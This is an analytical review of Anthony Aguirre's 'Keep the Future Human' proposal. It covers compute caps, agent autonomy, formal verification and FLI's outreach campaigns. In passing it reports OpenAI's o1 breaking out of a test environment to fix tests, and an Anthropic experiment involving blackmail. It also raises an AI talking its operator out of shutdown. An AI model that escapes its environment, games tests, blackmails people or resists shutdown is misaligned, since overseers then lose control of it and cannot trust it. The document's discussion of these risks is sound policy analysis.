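The rate cap is generous. Running a language model takes roughly two operations per active parameter for each token, or fragment of a word. A model with a trillion active parameters therefore needs about 2 × 10^12 FLOP per token. At the cap, it could produce 50 million tokens a second, enough for a million copies writing 50 tokens a second each. If each copy were clever enough, Aguirre's starting cap would allow a server farm with "a million digital geniuses", which he writes that the world doesn't need.

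The total cap of 10^27 FLOP was never far above what companies were doing. When Aguirre published it, the largest model in Epoch AI's list was Grok-3, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly half the limit. Epoch AI still gives Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26, so none of its public estimates exceeds the cap. But it also finds that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year, doubling in just over five months. On that trend, somebody would have passed the cap around the end of 2025, and by December 2026 somebody very probably has.

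Outsiders cannot easily check how much compute a model used. Companies often don't publish the figures, and when Epoch AI estimated compute from test scores, its estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. With an error that large, a model estimated at 5 × 10^26 could be above or below the cap, so Aguirre is right to start with reporting. If models in use are already over the cap, governments would have to withdraw those models or raise the cap. Aguirre warns in a footnote that deployed systems are exceedingly difficult to roll back.

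Better algorithms are a more lasting problem. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the compute needed for a given performance fell 2.5-fold each year. If the same held for the most capable AI, the compute needed would fall about 98-fold in five years. An ability that took 10^27 FLOP at the start would then take about 10^25, which is Aguirre's threshold for reporting. To keep that ability out of reach, governments would have to lower the cap to about half the compute OpenAI used for GPT-4. Yet Epoch AI projects more than 200 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030, and concludes that regulators must either cope with that many models or raise their thresholds.

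Image recognition may be a poor guide to language models, but the figure is not obviously too pessimistic. Epoch AI reports that the price of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, partly because hardware got cheaper.

Aguirre says in the essay that the caps will become harder to maintain as hardware gets cheaper, and that better algorithms may make them irrelevant or force governments to tighten them. He defends them as a way to gain time, and a rough calculation supports him. Without a cap, fivefold growth in compute and a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency multiply to a 12.5-fold gain each year. A fixed cap leaves only the 2.5-fold gain, so five years of progress under the cap would equal a little under two years without it. The delay could be longer, because researchers also need compute to find better algorithms.

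Reasoning models weaken the caps in another way. They work through a problem at length before answering, so they gain ability from compute spent after training. A limit on training alone would not count that compute. Aguirre's cap on total compute does, but it hardly restrains these models, because a system that runs for a whole day at the maximum rate uses less than 1 per cent of the 10^27 FLOP allowed. In practice, only the rate cap, the more generous of the two, limits such a system.

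In Clearer Thinking's *AI* (2025), a podcast interview, Aguirre called compute limits "a pretty blunt instrument" and a backstop. He wants to rely mainly on safety standards, then on liability, with compute limits as the last defence. He expects algorithms to improve, but finds it hard to imagine arbitrarily powerful AI without much more compute. That is a reasonable defence of the limits as a barrier to superintelligence, but restraining AGI would still depend on standards and liability, which have to work against strong commercial pressure.

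### Do tools stay tools?

The writer Gwern Branwen described that pressure in 2016 in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which argued that tools would lose to agents on both price and intelligence. An agent saves its owner the time spent approving each step, and it learns more because it can choose what to try next.

The market has so far developed as Branwen expected. Epoch AI reported in autumn 2026 that the world's capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, and that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at market prices, was doubling roughly every month. The second figure is stronger evidence, because these expert users could easily have kept using a chatbot.

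*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a companion page to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes further, arguing that AI becomes more like an agent as developers train it on harder problems, whether or not they want this. Its example is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of a test environment to fix broken tests. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* is more hopeful, arguing that designers can set an agent's autonomy separately from its ability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and an outside body could certify that the agent does this.

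These positions are compatible, because one is about what a model tends to do and the other is about what people permit it to do. But a company can easily remove a rule that the agent must consult its user, and customers will pay for it to do so. In the Clearer Thinking interview, Aguirre agreed that a system that keeps coming back for instructions runs at human speed, and that market forces mostly favour autonomy. He thinks only government action can change this, by making the most dangerous combination expensive.

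Liability could work well for ordinary harms. If agents keep deleting files or losing money, insurers will charge more for them and some customers will choose tools instead. Liability is much weaker against catastrophe, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns. Aguirre accepts that liability is ultimately the wrong way to prevent large-scale harm, and wants it mainly because courts could apply it before regulators are ready. By May 2026 he was also arguing for access limits and external guardrails, in the Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*.

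### Can anyone prove that a system is safe?

Aguirre's strongest guarantee is formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property. In early 2025 this was practical for short programs and simple properties. He expected AI to extend it to the software around a model, and perhaps to AI itself.

Mathematicians have since taken up AI quickly. Epoch AI found that 25 per cent of the mathematics preprints posted in August 2026 acknowledged using it, up from 4 per cent in April, and 6 per cent credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. These figures cover all kinds of mathematical work, but AI that can contribute to new mathematics should also make formal proofs easier to write.

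However, a theorem has to be precise, and "a human can shut this system down" is too vague to prove. Someone first has to define which human, by what means, and whether it counts if the AI has talked the operator out of it. If that definition is wrong, a proof that the system meets it protects nobody. There is also no known way to state precisely what a network of a trillion uninterpretable numbers must never do in the world.

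Proof is more promising for the software around the model. A rule such as "This chip stops unless it receives a signed licence every hour" is close to something a programmer can define and prove, provided the hardware works as designed. Recent progress in mathematics therefore does more for Aguirre's enforcement system than for his hope of provably safe AI.

### A stricter plan

Aguirre compares his proposal with *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues. It would put all frontier AI development under a single international body, with outright prohibitions where Aguirre prefers graduated restrictions. In a note to the essay from the Future of Life Institute, he also endorses that plan, but expects it to need even more political will and coordination than his own.

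The stricter plan deals better with the pressure towards agents. Under Aguirre's rules, many companies would keep competing just below the line, and each could gain by making its tools slightly more autonomous than its rivals'. A single developer would have no rivals, but it would hold the most powerful AI in the world, and Aguirre devotes part of his ninth chapter to the danger of concentrating power like this. The developer would also have to find anyone doing frontier work in secret, which gets harder as better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed.

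## Whom did it reach, and how was it received?

Nobody seems to have published a dated view count for the explainer video or any figure for the interactive summary. The Future of Life Institute advertises more than 75 million views for its films about autonomous weapons but gives no count on its page for this video. The omission may mean that the audience was modest, but it is weak evidence.

A dispute about costs gives a rough upper limit on the explainer video's views. In September 2025, Abramovitch and Chen's *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (2025) credited FLI's podcast with 17 million views. A video maker replied that this was the total for FLI's whole YouTube channel, that the podcast had about 1 million, and that the three most popular videos, about autonomous weapons and nuclear war, had about 12 million. If he is right, and if the explainer video is on that channel, it had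 at most about 4 million views by then, and probably far fewer, because the 4 million also includes views of everything else on the channel.

The essay has firmer numbers. By June 2026 SSRN, an online library of working papers, had counted 1,354 downloads and 5,735 views of the abstract. Those totals go back to November 2023, so they include readers of the earlier paper, and they exclude people who read the essay on the campaign's site. FLI also sent links to the essay, the interactive summary and the videos to more than 44,000 newsletter subscribers, but did not report how many clicked.

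### What a view is worth

For comparison, 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, announced in early 2026 that its video "We're Not Ready for Superintelligence" had passed 10 million views. That video dramatises *AI 2027*, the scenario by Kokotajlo's group, and its plot is easier to make gripping than the policy FLI's video explains.

A view shows only that somebody started a video. Percy, in a comment on the cost study, points out that YouTube gives video makers no data on whether viewers understood it or agreed with it. Even willing viewers can be confused. Under 80,000 Hours' announcement of a later film about superintelligence, one admirer complained that the film had not made clear why the fictional AI behaved as it did.

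View counts also depend heavily on how a video is titled. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), the YouTuber Drew Spartz describes a video about an Anthropic experiment that flopped until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder". It then reached 10 million views with the same content. The channel matters too. ControlAI, a British campaign group, got just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026, but 1.8 million for an episode it sponsored on the popular channel SciShow. Hank Green, the channel's star, still leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us, so viewers of the sponsored episode may remain unconvinced too.

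Abramovitch and Chen tried to measure what AI safety videos achieve per dollar. They start with the minutes people spend watching and multiply them by three judgements of quality:

**views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment**

The audience factor is 1 for a random person in the world and higher for people with more influence. Fidelity is how well the video conveys an important message, compared with the average video by Robert Miles, an early AI safety YouTuber. Alignment runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the message matches what the scorer wants said.

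If a ten-minute video costs $10,000 and gets 100,000 views, and people watch a third of it on average, each dollar buys about 33 minutes of viewing. Abramovitch and Chen found that good channels achieve 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. To match them, this video would need quality factors that multiply to between 4.5 and 9. They estimate that paying people the average global wage to watch would buy 10 minutes per dollar, and that a Super Bowl advertisement would buy 24 after an adjustment for its American audience. Neither figure includes the cost of making the video.

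The method is useful for spotting waste, but it doesn't measure whether anybody changed their mind, and its results are sensitive to the inputs. The video maker who corrected FLI's total also recalculated his own score for TikTok and got 389 instead of 18, because the study had undercounted his viewing time about tenfold and he disagreed with its estimate of his costs. The alignment factor also depends on the scorer's view of AGI. Someone who wants AGI banned would score FLI's video close to 1, while someone who wants AGI soon would give it a negative score for the same audience.

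### FLI's promotion and other people's responses

Most of the early attention came from the Future of Life Institute's newsletter and podcast, and from Aguirre's interviews with Axios at South by Southwest and with TWiT. Axios and TWiT invited him, which is some evidence of outside interest, but an interview mostly lets an author make his case again.

The fullest response from another organisation was Project Liberty's newsletter *Should we slow the development of AI?* (2025), published less than three weeks after the launch. Project Liberty campaigns for people to have more control over the internet. The newsletter lists the Keep the Future Human campaign's six areas of risk, from concentration of power to environmental damage, and accurately explains Tool AI and the four measures. It also gives the optimists' case, including a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that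 AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. Project Liberty doubts that politicians will have the will to act, since a country that restrains itself may fall behind, but it doesn't examine the compute caps or consider whether Tool AI would remain a tool. It was hardly a neutral reviewer, since the newsletter discloses that FLI belongs to Project Liberty's alliance, and the Project Liberty Institute later signed FLI's declaration on AI.

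Independent criticism of the video and the interactive summary is scarce, and neither seems to have had a substantial review. Scholarly discussion of the essay is also hard to find. The critics of AI takeover arguments and of Tool AI mostly address ideas that Aguirre shares with other writers, not how the Future of Life Institute (FLI) presents them. On the Effective Altruism Forum, FLI's post advertising a contest based on the essay got 25 votes and no comments, while the cost study drew 59 comments. A contest notice gives people less to argue with, but the forum's readers debate AI risk at length and would normally have opinions about a plan to ban AGI.

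The wider movement has drawn plenty of hostile comment, though none of the critics cited here mentions *Keep the Future Human*. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump call AI safety campaigners "doomers" who hold back American progress. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. The newspaper also reports that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. That challenges any campaign built on urgency, though Aguirre's case also rests on replacement and concentrated power, which could happen without extinction.

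### The creative contest

FLI launched the Keep The Future Human Creative Contest on 3 September 2025 to get other people to adapt the essay. It offered five grand prizes of $10,000, ten runner-up prizes of $5,000 and up to five special prizes of $2,500. FLI took entries from 1 to 30 November. It accepted almost any digital format that took no more than 20 minutes to experience, and allowed entrants to use AI if they disclosed how much they used it.

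FLI evidently thought its own adaptations left gaps. Besides the animated explainer and the diagrams, its wish list included an interactive page for the appendixes, a plank for a political party's platform, and a computer game about managing a society as superintelligence arrives.

Aguirre and his colleagues judged the entries on three criteria:

- how well they engaged with the essay and served the contest's aims of spreading its ideas and prompting action
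- the quality of the craft
- how easily a wide range of people could get hold of them and enjoy them

The third criterion included a plan for distribution, for which FLI might add a grant of $500 or more. FLI also gave people a $30 voucher for each new entrant they referred. But entrants could not publish their work until 48 hours before the results, so the contest did little to spread the essay while it was running.

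Future of Life Institute's *Wrapping up 2025* (2025) reports more than 300 contest entries and over $100,000 in awards, including nine special prizes instead of the planned maximum of five. An earlier FLI contest about superintelligence in general, Future of Life Institute's *Superintelligence Imagined* (2024), drew just over 180 entries for a $70,000 pool. The increase is respectable, particularly as FLI advised entrants to read the full essay first, though the bigger pool and the vouchers may explain part of it.

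Three of the five grand prizes went to games. In *The AI After Tomorrow*, a board game by Beatrice Malfa and Paolo Tognozzi, two players cooperate to find four Solutions before six Consequences occur. The numbers match the campaign's four measures and six areas of risk, so players presumably learn its outline as they play. In Radina Kraeva's *The Alignment Game*, the player sets AI policy through seven decisions, on matters such as compute limits and liability, that lead to one of six futures. A game suits Aguirre's argument because his main claim is that AGI is a choice, and a player has to make that choice and face the result. But the designer decides what each choice leads to, so a player who loses by allowing AGI learns the designer's view of the risk, not whether it is right.

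Vin Sixsmith and Renzo Stadhouder won with *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, a 3D animation that covers the race and the four measures. It resembles the animated explainer on FLI's list. One of the special prizes went to *Popping the AI barrier*, a four-part series of Instagram posts with headings inspired by pop songs. Its makers wanted to reach young people, especially women, who care about technology but rarely read long essays. FLI has never named so specific an audience for its own video. Its announcement of the winners includes no viewer or player figures for them.

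### From the essay to the "pro-human" campaigns

In October 2025 FLI published the Superintelligence Statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that organised its own statement on extinction risk in 2023, reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. Polling released at the same time found that about two in three American adults thought superintelligence should not be created, at least until proven safe and controllable.

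The Statement, like the essay, calls for a conditional ban, but it leaves out AGI, the more disputed half of Aguirre's proposal, and has no compute caps, liability rules or licences. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, and others objected that it did not explain how a moratorium would work. Aguirre had published a detailed answer seven months earlier. FLI could have attached it, but many people who would sign a general call for a ban might have balked at hardware controls on chips. The writer Scott Alexander defended the Statement, arguing that agreeing on a goal motivates people to work out the details.

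FLI's American advertising campaign, "Protect What's Human", followed in February 2026. The National reported that FLI was spending $8 million on it, many times the contest's prize money. In one advertisement, the narrator wonders whether children will grow up with the friends, teachers and first dates that shaped their parents. Another celebrates the hands that built America and ends with the words "Protect what's human, regulate AI." Megan Garcia, who sued Google and Character.ai after her son's suicide, endorsed the campaign.

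The slogan is similar to the essay's title, and FLI's page for the campaign's supporters presents the essay as its plan. But the advertisements are about families, work and chatbots, and someone could support everything in them without having heard of the essay's triple intersection. The choice of topics was probably sensible. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its worries about AI, below job losses and damage to relationships.

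The best-documented connection is with the Pro-Human AI Declaration. In January 2026 FLI held a meeting in New Orleans, which Marianna Richardson of the G20 Interfaith Forum described in a post headed "Keep the Future Human". Aguirre opened the meeting by arguing for AI as a tool and against what he called a "race to replace" people. He asked the participants to produce a declaration of shared principles by the end, and they did. FLI launched the declaration on 4 March with Hardin's *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (2026), a press release that presented the principles as the goals of an emerging movement.

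Future of Life Institute's *What does it mean to be "pro-human"?* counts 33 principles under five themes, the first being "Keeping Humans in Charge". The endorsers range from Steve Bannon to Ralph Nader and include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the American Federation of Teachers. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) also lists the G20 Interfaith Forum Association, so Richardson, like Project Liberty, was writing about an ally.

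Aguirre's ideas clearly reached the meeting, but he runs FLI and would have brought them even if nobody had watched the video. No one has shown that the adaptations won over any signatory. The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that FLI's new allies do not necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears, and attributes its opportunity to a recent surge of bipartisan discontent with AI companies.

Some of the language has since spread further. *Stop the Race to Replace Humans*, a petition for the Declaration from the international campaign group Ekō, contrasts the race with "trustworthy and controllable AI tools". Ekō says the people behind the Declaration asked for its help, which explicitly links the petition to FLI, but only the wording connects it to the essay. In September, Scripps News' *Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies* (2026) cited a warning from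 Aguirre that machines could end up running civilisation. After the US midterm elections in November, FLI's head of US policy declared victory in Kleinman's *The pro-human movement is winning* (2026). By December, FLI's homepage carried the headline "Fighting for a human future". Its list of recent projects included the Declaration, "Protect What's Human" and a Pro-Human Assembly that FLI had held in Washington, but not *Keep the Future Human*.
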